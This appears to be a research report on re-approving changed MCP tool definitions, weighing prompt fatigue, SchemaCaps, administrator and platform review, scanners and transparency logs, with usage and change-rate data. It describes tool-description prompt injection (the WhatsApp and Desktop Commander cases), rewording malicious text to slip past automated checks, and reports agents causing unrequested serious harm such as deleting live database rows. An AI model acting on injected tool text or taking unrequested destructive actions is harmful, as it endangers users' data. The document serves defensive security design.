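Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many users click reflexively. The figure is weak evidence by itself, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of the prompts if 97% of the commands were acceptable. Anthropic agrees that most of the commands are probably safe.

The way people change their settings is stronger evidence. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command. Another 43% have rules that allow anything written for an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can run other commands. The share of users with such rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every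 five weeks. 62% of users had either turned on a mode that skips permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

These numbers support the stronger version of the critics' argument, because many people who got too many prompts removed them instead of just not reading them, and so lost protection against the rare dangerous command. Something similar could happen with re-approval. A user who tires of it might tell the client to accept every future change from a server. That user would be no worse protected against rug pulls than most people today, whose clients never ask for re-approval. But if the only way to stop these prompts is a setting that also turns off other prompts, the user loses those protections too.

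Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm (at least on the scale of deleting rows from a live database) that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These sessions involved real work and real stakes, but people who kept manual approval may have had different tasks and habits from those who opted for auto mode.

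### From single commands to changed definitions

People in Anthropic's experiment reviewed single commands, not changed tool definitions. Anthropic says developers can face dozens or even hundreds of these decisions a day. Few people are likely to see 50 re-approval prompts in one sitting, so the early catch rate of 17% is probably a better guide to how they would respond than the later 5%.

On the other hand, people will see the re-approval prompt in the same program where they already approve commands. If it has the same layout and "Approve" button as the command prompts, they may well treat it as one more of them. The experiment does not show whether attention recovers when a different kind of request interrupts a run of familiar ones.

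The two kinds of prompt also require different judgements. The testers had to recognise one clearly dangerous command, whereas someone re-approving a tool may have to spot a single harmful sentence added to a description that can run to several paragraphs. The `shell` argument in Desktop Commander would be harder to judge than a command that deletes a disk, because it has legitimate uses. But a re-approval prompt can show the old and new versions side by side, which helps the reader see where to start and would probably have exposed the WhatsApp attack.

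Each decision also matters more. Approving a command lets it run once, whereas accepting a definition lets the model read it in every later session. By Herley's reasoning, that makes a minute of reading more worthwhile. It also makes a careless click more harmful.

The automated check's 89% figure doesn't apply to changed tool definitions either. The classifier that Anthropic describes reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and judges whether an action fits what the user asked for, not whether a new tool definition is acceptable. In the WhatsApp attack, it might have stopped the message to a stranger's number, but only after the model had read the attacker's instructions.

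Claude Code can ask users to approve a plan before it starts work. In Anthropic's data, users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts. The same population of users that clicks through command prompts does push back on some requests, which should make the critics less sure of their case.

Plans, however, have an advantage over most prompts because they concern the user's own task, and the user knows what the result should be. Users probably reject many plans because they prefer another approach, not because they see a danger. Reading a plan is therefore often worth the effort, which meets the condition in Herley's argument, and plans that deserve rejection are common enough that the rare-target effect should hardly matter. A changed tool definition is about as long as a short plan, but the user didn't ask for it and will usually find nothing wrong with it. The 39%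 shows that people can be attentive to an agent's requests, but it gives little reason to expect the same attention when a tool definition changes only to correct a spelling mistake.

Researchers have begun to study how people respond to attacks through MCP. Huang and colleagues mention a paper by Song and colleagues that covers rug pulls among other attacks and includes a user study. The study had 20 participants, too few to measure very precisely how often people catch an attack.

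### Browser warnings that most people heeded

Laboratory studies once made browser warnings look almost useless, because in several of them more than half of the participants clicked through. Akhawe and Felt then measured what people did on their own computers, using data on 25.4 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome from May and June 2013. The data came from users who shared usage statistics with the browsers' makers. The table gives the share of warnings that users overrode.

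| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing site | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL warning | 33.0% | 70.2% |

In five of the six cases, most people did not click through. Click-through rates as low as 7% and 9% would be impossible if people learned to ignore every security prompt.

Part of the pattern fits Herley's argument. Browsers based their malware and phishing warnings on a list that Google maintains, and these warnings were very rarely false. SSL warnings often resulted from badly configured websites rather than attacks. People overrode a larger share of the SSL warnings, as one would expect if they had learned from experience which warnings to believe.

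But that doesn't explain why Chrome's users overrode SSL warnings more than twice as often as Firefox's. Akhawe and Felt suggest several causes. On some important sites, such as PayPal and Twitter, Chrome gave users no way to override the warning, and its figures left those cases out. They estimate that this could account for at most 15 of the 37 percentage points between the browsers. Another possible cause is that Firefox by default remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome asked again at every visit. If someone turned back from one site but visited another nine times despite the warning, Firefox would record two warnings and one override, or 50%, while Chrome would record ten warnings and nine overrides, or 90%. A client that pins tool definitions remembers the user's decision, as Firefox did.

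Several details in the same study should interest anyone who designs a re-approval prompt:

- Extra clicks did little to deter people. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks to override and Firefox's only one, yet Chrome's users overrode it more often.
- Hardly anyone looked for more information. Users clicked "Help me understand" on 1.6% of Chrome's SSL warnings, and nobody in the Firefox sample opened the "Technical Details". A client that hides the comparison of old and new text behind a link should expect few people to see it.
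- Technical skill may not make people more careful. Firefox users on Linux, who are probably more expert than average, overrode 35% of phishing warnings, against 9% of those on Windows. Linux offers no extra protection against phishing.

Felt and colleagues then tested whether a better design could change behaviour. In June and July 2014 they showed different SSL warnings to users of pre-release versions of Chrome. With the existing warning, 30.9% of users turned back. New, simpler text in the old layout raised this only to 32.1%. The same text in a new layout raised it to 58.3%. The new layout had a bright blue button for leaving the site, and users had to click "Advanced" to see the link for continuing.

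Google adopted the new warning for all users in August 2014. The share of warnings that people heeded rose from 37% to 62%, and several months later it was still 61%. If people had heeded the warning only because it looked new, the figure should have fallen. Most users saw at most one SSL warning a month, which may be too few to cause habituation. This is encouraging for re-approval prompts if they are equally rare. But rarity alone did not make people heed warnings, since they had overridden most of the old ones.

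The redesign made people obey the warning more than it made them understand it. In a survey, Felt and colleagues showed people the text of a warning and asked whether ignoring it while checking their email might let malicious software onto their computer or let a hacker read their email. The second answer is correct. With the new text, 49% chose it, about the rate expected from guessing, compared with 38% for Chrome's old text. In *An experience sampling study of user reactions to browser warnings* (2018), Reeder, Felt and colleagues noted that redesigns had raised adherence but that many people still seemed not to understand the warnings.

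For SSL warnings, this kind of obedience may be good enough. Google could steer everyone away from the suspect site because leaving is the cautious choice and usually only a minor inconvenience. The designer of a re-approval prompt has no such safe default. If most changes to tool definitions are harmless, a prompt that pushes people to refuse will mostly take useful tools away from them, and they may learn to resent it. A prompt that leaves the choice open depends on the user to tell a harmful change from a harmless one. The browser data can't show how well people do that, because Felt and colleagues did not know which warnings came from real attacks. Anthropic's experiment did measure whether people recognise a dangerous request, and they did badly.

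Akhawe and Felt found signs of warning fatigue, so they wrote that anyone who adds a new warning should first work out how often people will see it.

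## The case for pinning every change but asking people rarely

Re-approval at every change requires the client to detect that a tool definition has changed and the user to decide whether to accept the new one. Detection needs no human attention, because a program only has to compare two hashes. Supporters of a third position want clients to check for every change but rarely ask users to decide.

Something else then has to decide which changes can go through without asking the user. It could be a fixed rule, an administrator, the company that runs the platform, or a program that screens the new text. Any of these can be wrong, and attackers will tailor their changes to get past whichever one is used. Some supporters also want a public log of tool definitions, which wouldn't approve or block changes but could reveal a server that gives different people different text.

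### Asking only when a tool gains authority

Under SchemaCaps, a rule that Ameur and colleagues published in November 2026, the client asks the user to re-approve a tool only if its new input schema would let calls do something that the approved schema ruled out. The rule concerns "authority-bearing" arguments, whose values can change what a tool acts on, where it sends data, whose account it uses or how it runs. These include the `shell` argument in Desktop Commander and a web address where a tool sends its results, but not a page number or a search filter.

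Let S be the approved input schema, S′ the new one, and K the set of authority-bearing arguments. Write π_K[S] for all the combinations of values that those arguments can take in calls that S accepts. The client accepts the new schema without asking only if

π_K[S′] ⊆ π_K[S].

The old schema must already have allowed every combination of argument values that the new one allows. If a call leaves out an argument, the argument takes the schema's default. If the schema states no default, the value is ⊥, which means the server decides.

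Desktop Commander's old schema rejected any call that included `shell`, so the argument's only possible value was ⊥ (absent). The new schema allows ⊥ or any text. Because the new set of values is not a subset of the old one, the client withholds the tool and asks the user.

Programmers often judge an update by whether it is backward compatible, meaning that the new schema still accepts every call the old one accepted. That is the opposite condition, [S] ⊆ [S′], and Desktop Commander's update met it. A client that asked only about incompatible updates would have accepted `shell` without asking. It would also ask about an update that makes an optional argument required. Such an update can break old calls, but it gives the agent no new power, so SchemaCaps accepts it silently.

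The condition covers combinations because arguments can depend on each other. Suppose a schema requires either an item's ID or its full path, and a later version requires neither. The agent can now omit both and leave the server to choose the item. When a schema links arguments this way, the client can't check them one at a time, so it asks the user to re-approve the tool.

The client keeps its own list of arguments that carry no authority, ignores the server's claims about them, and treats every other argument as authority-bearing. Without a list, it asks for re-approval even when a tool adds a page-number argument, yet in a test on real servers it still needed only about a third as many re-approvals as pinning the entire definition. Ameur and colleagues also tested a program that guesses from an argument's name whether it carries authority. By their own judgement, a quarter of the arguments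 it flagged carried no authority, and it missed at least 40% of those that did, including `saveScript`.

Ameur and colleagues proved that an attacker can't widen a tool's authority through a series of small silent changes if each one meets the condition, because each new set of values then lies inside the one before. The proof assumes that the client compares each pair of schemas correctly, which they tested but did not prove. An earlier version of the rule silently accepted 27 of 330 authority-widening changes in an artificial benchmark. After they fixed two oversights, the rule missed none of these, and none of 333 in a second set. It also required approval for 123 of the 270 changes in the first benchmark that added no authority.

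They then applied the rule to recorded tool lists from six real updates. In one, a GitLab server gained an argument for choosing the target project, and in another, Firecrawl gained one for the address where results are delivered. SchemaCaps withheld all six tools, as plain pinning would have, whereas a compatibility check accepted them all. Because SchemaCaps identifies the argument that widened, a client could ask the user a specific question, such as whether the agent may choose its own command interpreter. Users could probably answer that more easily than they could judge whether a long definition looks safe.

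SchemaCaps ignores descriptions, so a client that relied on it would have loaded the fact-of-the-day tool's instructions about WhatsApp without asking. Ameur and colleagues acknowledge this and say the rule is not meant to protect against instructions hidden in descriptions. The rule also accepts a narrower schema, even if the server changes the description or the tool's behaviour at the same time.

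Clients that adopted SchemaCaps alone would encourage attackers to put harmful changes in descriptions, which Invariant Labs' experiment suggests are an especially effective place for them anyway. The rule therefore needs a separate check on text. When SchemaCaps wrongly accepts a change, the user suffers the loss without having seen a prompt. A program makes the decisions that the rule takes away from the user, so no one else has to make them. But Ameur and colleagues warn that users may still rubber-stamp the remaining prompts, and they have not tested the rule on users.

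### Review by an administrator

An organisation can have one trained person review changes for everyone who uses a tool, as Trail of Bits advises where servers change often. OpenAI's ChatGPT works this way for companies and universities that connect MCP servers of their choice. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT keeps a "frozen" copy of the server's tools and inputs once an administrator approves the connection. Later changes take effect only when an administrator reviews and publishes them. In the version for large organisations, the administrator sees a comparison of the old and new definitions, and new tools start switched off.

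Central review saves a lot of time. If 500 employees each spend a minute on a changed definition, they use more than eight hours in total. A security engineer could spend a full hour on it, and perhaps read the server's code too, in about an eighth of that time. Herley's argument raised the problem that the user spends the time while the employer bears the loss, and central review fixes this by having the employer bear both.

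But under central review, one careless approval exposes everybody. Suppose each of the 500 employees would recognise a malicious change with probability *p*. If they decide separately, an average of 500(1 − *p*) accept it. If one reviewer with the same *p* decides for all of them, the average is the same, but either all 500 are exposed or none are. The organisation also loses the chance that one alert employee will report the attack. Central review is therefore safer only if the reviewer is better than ordinary users at recognising malicious changes, which seems likely for an engineer with an hour to spend.

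Having a reviewer approve changes also shifts the fatigue from users to the reviewer. An administrator responsible for dozens of servers sees more harmless changes than any single user does, and experts overlook rare targets too, as the radiologists did. An employer can at least limit the reviewer's workload, or plant test attacks in the queue to measure how many the reviewer catches.

If a server's tools no longer match the frozen copy, calls can fail, and ChatGPT notifies neither the user nor the administrator that an update needs review. This spares administrators a stream of alerts, but in *MCP App updates / notification*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, Shay-NoodleSeed complained that the app "simply stops working" for users, and that many assume it is broken. The respondent called this a known limitation.

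This design has a security advantage over a prompt that people can click away. If an administrator ignores a change, the old text stays in place, which may break the tool but doesn't expose files to theft. But an administrator who first hears of an update from annoyed colleagues is under pressure to approve it quickly. OpenAI holds the organisation responsible for checking that a server is safe, and people who use agents at home have no administrator to do this.

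### Reviewed copies in ChatGPT's directory and on Windows

The company that runs a platform can review tools for all of its users. OpenAI has a public directory of plugins, which are packages that can connect ChatGPT to an MCP server. To list a plugin there, a developer has to verify their identity and submit the plugin for review, with five examples of requests it should handle and three it should not.

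OpenAI used to require a new review for every change after publication, however small. A developer in the forum thread *Widget uri versioning and app resubmission* quotes guidelines under which tool names, signatures and descriptions were "locked for safety" once published. In summer 2026, jbrodriguez reported in *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin* that ChatGPT kept using a tool's old description after it was changed, even after a reinstallation. The reply explained that ChatGPT stores a reviewed snapshot.

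OpenAI's current rule, in *Upload and submit your plugin*, is looser. OpenAI scans each published server every day, and eligible changes go live once they pass automated checks. If the checks flag a change to a tool, ChatGPT keeps using the approved definition, but the plugin's other tools can still update. The developer can correct the definition or appeal to OpenAI's review team. So for most updates to existing tools, a person looks at the change only if the developer appeals. OpenAI may have wanted to reduce its reviewers' workload, to let developers release updates faster, or both.

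Because the model reads OpenAI's stored copy of the definition, a server also can't show a harmful description to one target and a harmless one to everyone else. Pinning on separate computers doesn't prevent this. But calls still go to the developer's live server, as a reply in *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission* points out, so an operator could change what a tool does without changing its text, as in the Daily Wallpaper example.

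Microsoft's rule for Windows is stricter. A server may not change its definitions while it runs. *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025) made this a condition for entering the Windows 11 registry of MCP servers, along with signed code. According to Microsoft's *Register an MCP server with an MCP bundle*, which documents a pre-release version, the developer's package includes a manifest that lists every tool with its description and schemas. The list of tools the server sends when it runs must match the manifest exactly, or the server can't run in the default mode.

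The fact-of-the-day server would have failed this test, because no single manifest could match both of its descriptions. The rule also excludes some honest servers, such as those that reveal most of their tools only after the user logs in. An attacker could still publish an update whose manifest contains the harmful text, because the test checks only that the server and its manifest agree, not that either is safe. The signature would at least identify the publisher and make it possible to revoke the package.

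A platform's mistake can reach every user at once, and users bear most of the harm. Developers carry much of the everyday burden. On ChatGPT, they must keep their servers compatible with the approved definitions until the new ones go live, and on Windows, they must update the manifest with every change. OpenAI's reviewers are at less risk of fatigue than if they read every update, but only because automated checks decide the updates they don't read.

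### Automated screening of changed text

Researchers have tested several programs that look for malicious text, but on complete tool descriptions and similar documents, not on changes. The most favourable result comes from *Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks* (2026), which found that trained text classifiers were highly capable of recognising malicious tool descriptions. No particular feature identified these descriptions, so the classifiers had to judge each text as a whole.

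Other tests went worse. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) tested scanners on skills, which are written instructions that an agent loads much as it loads tool descriptions. A Cisco scanner assisted by a language model detected 85% of the malicious skills but also flagged 40 of 60 harmless ones. If it did equally well on changed tool definitions, people would still have to review two thirds of the harmless changes, and 15% of the attacks would get through unseen.

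*VIPER-MCP* (2026) offers an explanation for false alarms by another Cisco product. The product's language model reads a tool's description but not its code, so it mistakes powerful tools for unsafe ones. For example, it may flag a safe tool that deletes files because the description has to mention deletion.

Scanners that registries already use also have trouble. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) studied ClawHub, a public registry of skills for the AI agent OpenClaw. ClawHub shows results from three scanners, which disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three had assessed. To find out which scanner to believe, two people with software security experience reviewed 180 cases without seeing the scanners' results. They marked a case as a concern if it warranted human review. The table gives estimates for the pool of 276 cases from which Xiong and Zhang drew the 180.

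| Scanner | Share of concerns it flagged | Share of other cases it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61% | 19% |
| Static analysis (fixed rules) | 22% | 5% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 15% |

Using all three scanners together would not solve the problem, because the reviewers found a concern in about 24% of the cases that no scanner had flagged. But the study counted more than attacks as concerns, so the scanners may do better against plainly malicious text.

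Automated checks are also more reliable for some questions than for others. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) manually checked 294 security weaknesses that a program had reported in MCP server code. When the program only had to recognise a narrow pattern, such as a software dependency with no fixed version, up to 93% of its reports were correct. Only 17% were correct for command injection, where the answer depends on what the code later does with a piece of text. By analogy, a program should be good at recognising invisible characters in a tool description, but worse at judging whether a new instruction suits the tool's purpose.

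A change may be easier to screen than a complete document, because the program can compare it with the approved version. For example, a trivia tool whose description was suddenly about WhatsApp messages would stand out. None of these tests measured how much the comparison helps.

Supporters usually want people to decide the doubtful cases. Suppose the screening program flags a share *s* of malicious changes, and a person who sees only flagged changes recognises an attack with probability *q*. Together, the program and the person stop a share *s* · *q* of attacks. A person who saw every change and recognised attacks with probability *q*₀ would stop a share *q*₀. Screening therefore improves security only if *q* is greater than *q*₀ / *s*.

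If *s* is 61%, as it is for ClawHub's language-model scanner, seeing fewer prompts would have to make people about 1.6 times as good at recognising attacks. That is conceivable, since the people in Anthropic's test did much better early in a session than after 50 or more prompts. But people rarely see that many re-approval prompts, so reducing the number may help less.

A client or platform can also withhold any change the program flags instead of asking the user about it, as OpenAI's directory does. The program then stops a share *s* of attacks, except those that get through on appeal, and its false alarms delay changes by honest developers. Anthropic's automated check stopped 89% of dangerous commands, which suggests that this approach can work far better than relying on users, though that check judged actions rather than definitions.

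The hardest problem is that attackers could keep rewording an instruction until it passes OpenAI's checks. OpenAI shows developers what the checks found and lets them request another scan, which helps honest developers correct their text but could also make this rewording easier. The identity check makes repeated attempts riskier for the attacker. If one succeeds, the plugin's users are harmed, possibly without any person having seen the text first.

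### Public logs of tool definitions

A client that pins definitions on a user's own computer can't check whether other people receive the same text, which is why Ameur and colleagues suggested a public log. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, proposes one for a different reason, which is to let organisations check the tools of servers that require a login without logging in first. The log would be modelled on Certificate Transparency, the public record of certificates issued to websites. A server's operator would submit each version of its tool schemas to the log, and nobody could alter or delete old entries. When an organisation connects to the server, its gateway, a program between its agents and outside servers, would compare the hash the server reports with the log. If clients also checked the definitions they receive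 against the log, an attacker who wanted to send a special definition to one target would have to publish it there or risk a mismatch.

Outsiders can't easily compile such a record. When Sohail tried to connect to servers from two public registries in June 2025, 76 were reachable, but 63 required a login before listing their tools, and only seven could be scanned. Kraishan examined all 72,606 version records in the official MCP registry in August 2026 and found no tool definitions, because the registry's format has no place for them.

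Logging tool definitions is still mostly a proposal. Sohail presents the log as a design direction, not a tested solution. *ADR 012 Transparency Log* (2026), a design document from an open-source project, proposes recording signatures of tool definitions in Rekor, an existing public log for signed software. The project plans this only for its enterprise version.

A log records definitions without checking whether they are harmful. If an attacker sends everyone the same harmful definition and logs it properly, every client will find a match, so somebody has to read the entries and raise the alarm. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes a program that watches Rekor and notifies a software package's maintainers about new signatures connected with the package. If a thief uses a maintainer's identity to release a harmful version, the maintainer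 can recognise the problem without studying the version's contents, because they know they released nothing that day.

This is a much easier judgement than a re-approval prompt requires, and the notices are unlikely to cause fatigue if maintainers see only their own releases. But the notices don't help if the maintainer is the attacker. Users then depend on volunteers or security companies to find one harmful entry among many ordinary ones, and bear the loss if nobody does.

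Some operators will also have reasons not to take part. A company may not want to publish descriptions of its internal tools, and a server that tailors its tools to each user's permissions would have many legitimate versions to log. Operators could log only hashes, which would still let clients check that they had received a logged version, but then nobody could search the log for harmful instructions.

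## How often tool definitions change, and what that means for a prompt

If tool definitions rarely changed, supporters and critics of re-approval would have little to disagree about, because users would see too few prompts to get used to them. Most Chrome users saw at most one SSL warning a month, and at that frequency the redesigned warning kept its effect. If definitions change every day or two, the evidence on people clicking through long runs of prompts becomes more relevant.

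Four studies from 2026 measured how often MCP servers change. Two compared tool definitions, and the other two compared entries in the official MCP registry, a public catalogue of servers. Those entries do not contain the definitions that a model reads.

### Changes in tool definitions

Ameur and colleagues counted how many re-approval prompts different rules would cause. They ran releases of MCP server packages published between January 2025 and September 2026 and recorded the tools each release listed. The packages included the MCP project's reference servers and some of the most downloaded third-party servers on npm, the main registry for JavaScript software. The researchers sampled at most 20 releases per package, and 604 releases of 39 packages (26 official and 13 third-party) responded.

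They then compared successive releases of each package. The table shows how often a client would have prompted users to re-approve tools that existed in both releases.

| When the client asks | Official | Third-party | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At any change to the definition | 109 | 1,895 | 2,004 |
| At any change to the input schema | 87 | 1,110 | 1,197 |
| When SchemaCaps requires it | 40 | 605 | 645 |
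| When the new schema breaks old calls | 24 | 593 | 617 |

Pinning the whole definition leads to about three times as many prompts as SchemaCaps, which prompts users only when a new schema may widen a tool's authority. Much of the difference comes from 807 changes that affected only a description or a title. A client that ignores those changes shows its users far fewer prompts, but it would also miss the fact-of-the-day attack.

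SchemaCaps prompts for re-approval about as often as a rule that checks only for broken calls, but for different changes. That rule accepted 412 changes that widened a schema without prompting.

All of these rules also require approval for the 907 tools that were new in a release. With those included, full pinning needs 2,911 approvals and SchemaCaps needs 1,552, so SchemaCaps reduces approvals by a little under half, rather than by about two thirds.

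Most of the prompts would have been about unimportant changes. Ameur and colleagues checked by hand and found at least 76 changes that added or widened an authority-bearing argument, such as `shell` in Desktop Commander. That is about one in 26 prompts under full pinning and one in eight or nine under SchemaCaps. These changes look like ordinary new features, not attacks, but the argument from consent implies they are still worth asking about.

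The third-party packages made up a third of the sample but accounted for 95% of the prompts under full pinning, so the number of prompts people see depends heavily on which servers they use. A client that pinned the whole definition of an average official server would show far fewer prompts than one that applied SchemaCaps to an average third-party server.

Ameur and colleagues did not choose the packages at random, and they present the results as a measure of the burden each rule imposes, not as a rate for all MCP servers. They tested only programs that run on the user's computer, but many servers are remote. *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found 49,562 records in the official registry on 24 October 2026, of which 31,326 were active and gave a usable web address for a remote server. The operator of a remote server can change its tool definitions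 without publishing a release, so a count of releases can't show how often this happens.

*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, also found frequent changes. It examined 9,273 versions of 515 servers published on npm and compared the tools in each server's first version with those in its latest. Developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed or replaced another 22.1%, so fewer than half remained unchanged.

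These percentages can't be converted into a number of prompts, because a tool that changed ten times between the first and latest versions counts once, and Liu and colleagues give no rate per month. They also had to leave out servers that no longer ran, which may have had different histories. But the study does show that tool definitions also change outside the 39 packages in the smaller sample.

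Liu and colleagues found that the most common changes on npm were edits to a tool's description and the addition of new tools. They also tracked remote servers on Smithery, a hosting platform, where developers more often edited an argument's description or added an optional argument. SchemaCaps would ignore the edited descriptions in both places, but a client that pins the whole definition would ask the user about each edit.

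Honest changes can also make agents perform worse. Liu and colleagues had a language model make realistic updates to servers, then gave agents the same tasks again. GPT-5.4's performance fell by 13.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 14.4%. In one task, a tool for finding train tickets had gained optional arguments for the minimum and maximum price. GPT-5.4 set both to zero and found no trains. A user reviewing this change would probably have approved it, since the new arguments look harmless and useful. A record of the change would still help someone work out why the agent had stopped finding tickets.

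Counts like these miss changes in a tool's behavior that leave its definition unchanged. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly tested 59 tools from published servers over eleven weeks. Seven began to return different responses, even though the researchers had kept the server versions the same.

### Changes in registry entries

Kraishan compared successive versions of entries in an August 2026 copy of the official registry. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their short description, the software package to install or the web address to connect to. A smaller group, 4.2%, had kept their name but moved to a different host. An attacker who took over a server's name might do the same, although Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine.

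Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry for 89 days, from 30 April to 28 July 2026. Within 30 days, only 3.3% of descriptions had changed, but 11.9% of entries had changed in some way. Three quarters of entries never changed during the study, and the most active 5% of servers produced 61% of the changes.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether change is common mostly because they used different denominators. Kraishan's 51.1% excludes servers that had published only one version. Of all 21,643 servers in the registry, 21% changed. In Bharti's data, about 25% of servers changed at least once.

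Neither study measured tool definitions. A registry description introduces the whole server in at most 100 characters, while a tool's description can run to several paragraphs. A developer can change either one without changing the other, so 3.3% a month is not a reliable estimate of how often users would see re-approval prompts. Obscure servers also count as much as popular ones in the registry. Half of the servers in Kraishan's census had at most one star on GitHub, the site where most of their developers publish code, and many may have hardly any users.

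Still, Bharti's results suggest two patterns that could also hold for tool definitions. The first is that the same servers change repeatedly. Of the servers that changed in the first half of the study, 31.2% changed again in the second half, compared with 4.4% of those that had been stable. Because of this repetition, extrapolating from the daily rate would overestimate how many servers change. About 1.5% of entries changed on a typical day. If those changes had been spread randomly across servers, about 36% of servers would have changed within 30 days, three times the share that Bharti observed.

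Tool definitions change most often on new servers. Among servers that Bharti could follow from their first week to their tenth, the rate fell from 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days to 6.9. More than half of the remote servers that Wang and colleagues randomly sampled in October 2026 had first appeared in the registry within about the previous two months. People who try new tools would probably see more re-approval prompts than those who stay with established ones.

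A server's move to a different host is a better occasion for a prompt than most changes. Kraishan recorded 441 such moves in 37,160 updates, about one in 84, so users would seldom see a prompt limited to this case. Kraishan recommends that clients treat a new host as a new version that needs consent. This prompt would not catch an attacker who changes a tool definition without moving the server.

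### How many prompts a user would see

The data from Ameur and colleagues allow a rough estimate. If a client pins whole definitions, 2,004 prompts over 39 packages and 21 months comes to

2,004 / (39 × 21) ≈ 2.4 prompts per package per month.

A user with ten such servers would see about 24 prompts a month. The next table shows the same calculation for other rules and other choices of server.

| Prompts per month with ten servers | Whole definition | Input schema only | SchemaCaps |
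|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 39 packages | 24 | 15 | 8 |
| Official packages only | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Third-party packages only | 69 | 41 | 22 |

Someone who uses ten official servers would see a prompt about every two weeks, which is not much more often than Chrome's users saw SSL warnings. Someone who uses ten popular third-party servers would see more than two a day. The critics' worry about habituation applies much more strongly to the second person, who would still see a prompt on most working days even with SchemaCaps.

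These figures are rough, partly because the 39 packages had many releases that the researchers did not sample. Across the 45 packages they started with, they sampled 657 of 1,856 releases. If the unsampled releases changed as many tools on average as the sampled ones, the rate would be about 6.8 prompts per package per month instead of 2.4. That may be too high, because a comparison of two sampled releases already includes the changes made in any releases between them.

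The calculation also treats every package as if it had existed for all 21 months. A package that first appeared in 2026 had less time to change, so its true monthly rate is higher than calculated. But people who update their servers only occasionally would see fewer prompts, because several edits to a tool would reach them as one change.

The prompts would also arrive less evenly than the average suggests. One server for automating mobile phones added two arguments for file paths to 37 of its tools. If the client asked about each tool separately, a user could face up to 37 nearly identical prompts after an update. In Anthropic's experiment, testers who had already seen at least 50 prompts in a session caught only about 5% of dangerous commands. Re-approval prompts are rare enough on most days to avoid that problem, but a large update could cause it within a few minutes.

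A client can avoid such bursts by asking once per release. In the sample, this would have cut the number of prompts from 2,004 to at most 337, because third-party servers had only 228 updates and official servers caused only 109 prompts. A user with ten average servers would see about four prompts a month instead of 24, and a user with ten third-party servers would see about eight instead of 69. The true numbers would be lower, since some updates changed no existing tool. Asking about new tools as well would add some prompts back, but only for releases that changed no existing tool.

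However, each prompt would then be longer. An average update to a third-party server changed about eight existing tools, and an attacker could hide one harmful sentence among many harmless edits. A client could shorten the prompt by grouping identical changes, so that the two file-path arguments appear once with a list of the 37 tools they affect. It could also let users refuse one tool and accept the rest. Nobody has tested whether people read one long prompt more carefully than eight short ones.

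Even 24 re-approval prompts a month is far fewer than the command approvals Claude Code users used to face. Automatic checks have since replaced many of those approvals, so a re-approval prompt might stand out more now than it would have in 2025. But users would still see one nearly every day, which is too often to surprise them.

### How much reading it takes to catch one attack

If almost every change is harmless, even attentive people also spend a lot of time reading for each attack they find. How much time depends on the base rate, which is the share of all changes that are malicious.

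Suppose that 1 change in 10,000 is malicious and that reading each change takes two minutes. Users would then spend about 333 hours reading, on average, for each malicious change they saw. If they recognised 13.6% of the attacks, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, they would spend about 2,450 hours for each attack they caught.

If *b* is the base rate of attacks, *t* the time it takes to read a prompt and *c* the probability that a reader recognises an attack, readers spend an average of *t* / (*b* · *c*) reading prompts for each attack they catch.

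Reading these prompts seems to give a single user little protection for the time it takes. Someone who sees 24 prompts a month would spend nearly ten hours a year reading them. If 1 in 10,000 changes is malicious, that person would see a malicious change about once every 34 years and catch one about once every 250 years.

Nobody has measured what share of tool definition changes are malicious, and the available evidence sets only a loose limit. Kraishan scanned 14,353 servers for hidden instructions in tool definitions, found none, and calculated an upper limit of 0.027% of servers. But the scanner had recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 code repositories, and using that number in the same formula gives a limit of about 0.09%, or 1 in 1,100. The scanner would also have missed well-disguised instructions, and the limit applies to published servers, not to changes. A server's tool definitions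 can change harmlessly for years before one malicious change, so the share of changes that are malicious could be much lower than the share of servers that are.

The next table shows how the result changes with the inputs. Only the 13.6% and 5% figures come from an experiment, and that experiment tested commands, not tool definitions.

| Malicious changes | Reading time per change | Attacks recognised | Hours of reading per catch |
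|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 minutes | 13.6% | 24,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 minutes | 5% | 6,670 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 minutes | 13.6% | 2,450 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 minutes | 50% | 670 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 seconds | 13.6% | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 minutes | 13.6% | 245 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 minutes | 50% | 67 |

The 2,450-hour estimate is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes that people read carefully but catch only as many attacks as testers who may barely have looked. Someone who spends two minutes comparing the old and new descriptions should recognise more than 13.6% of attacks, at least if they are as blatant as the WhatsApp one. People who glance at the prompt for five seconds might catch 13.6% or fewer, but they also spend far less time. Anthropic does not report how long its testers took.

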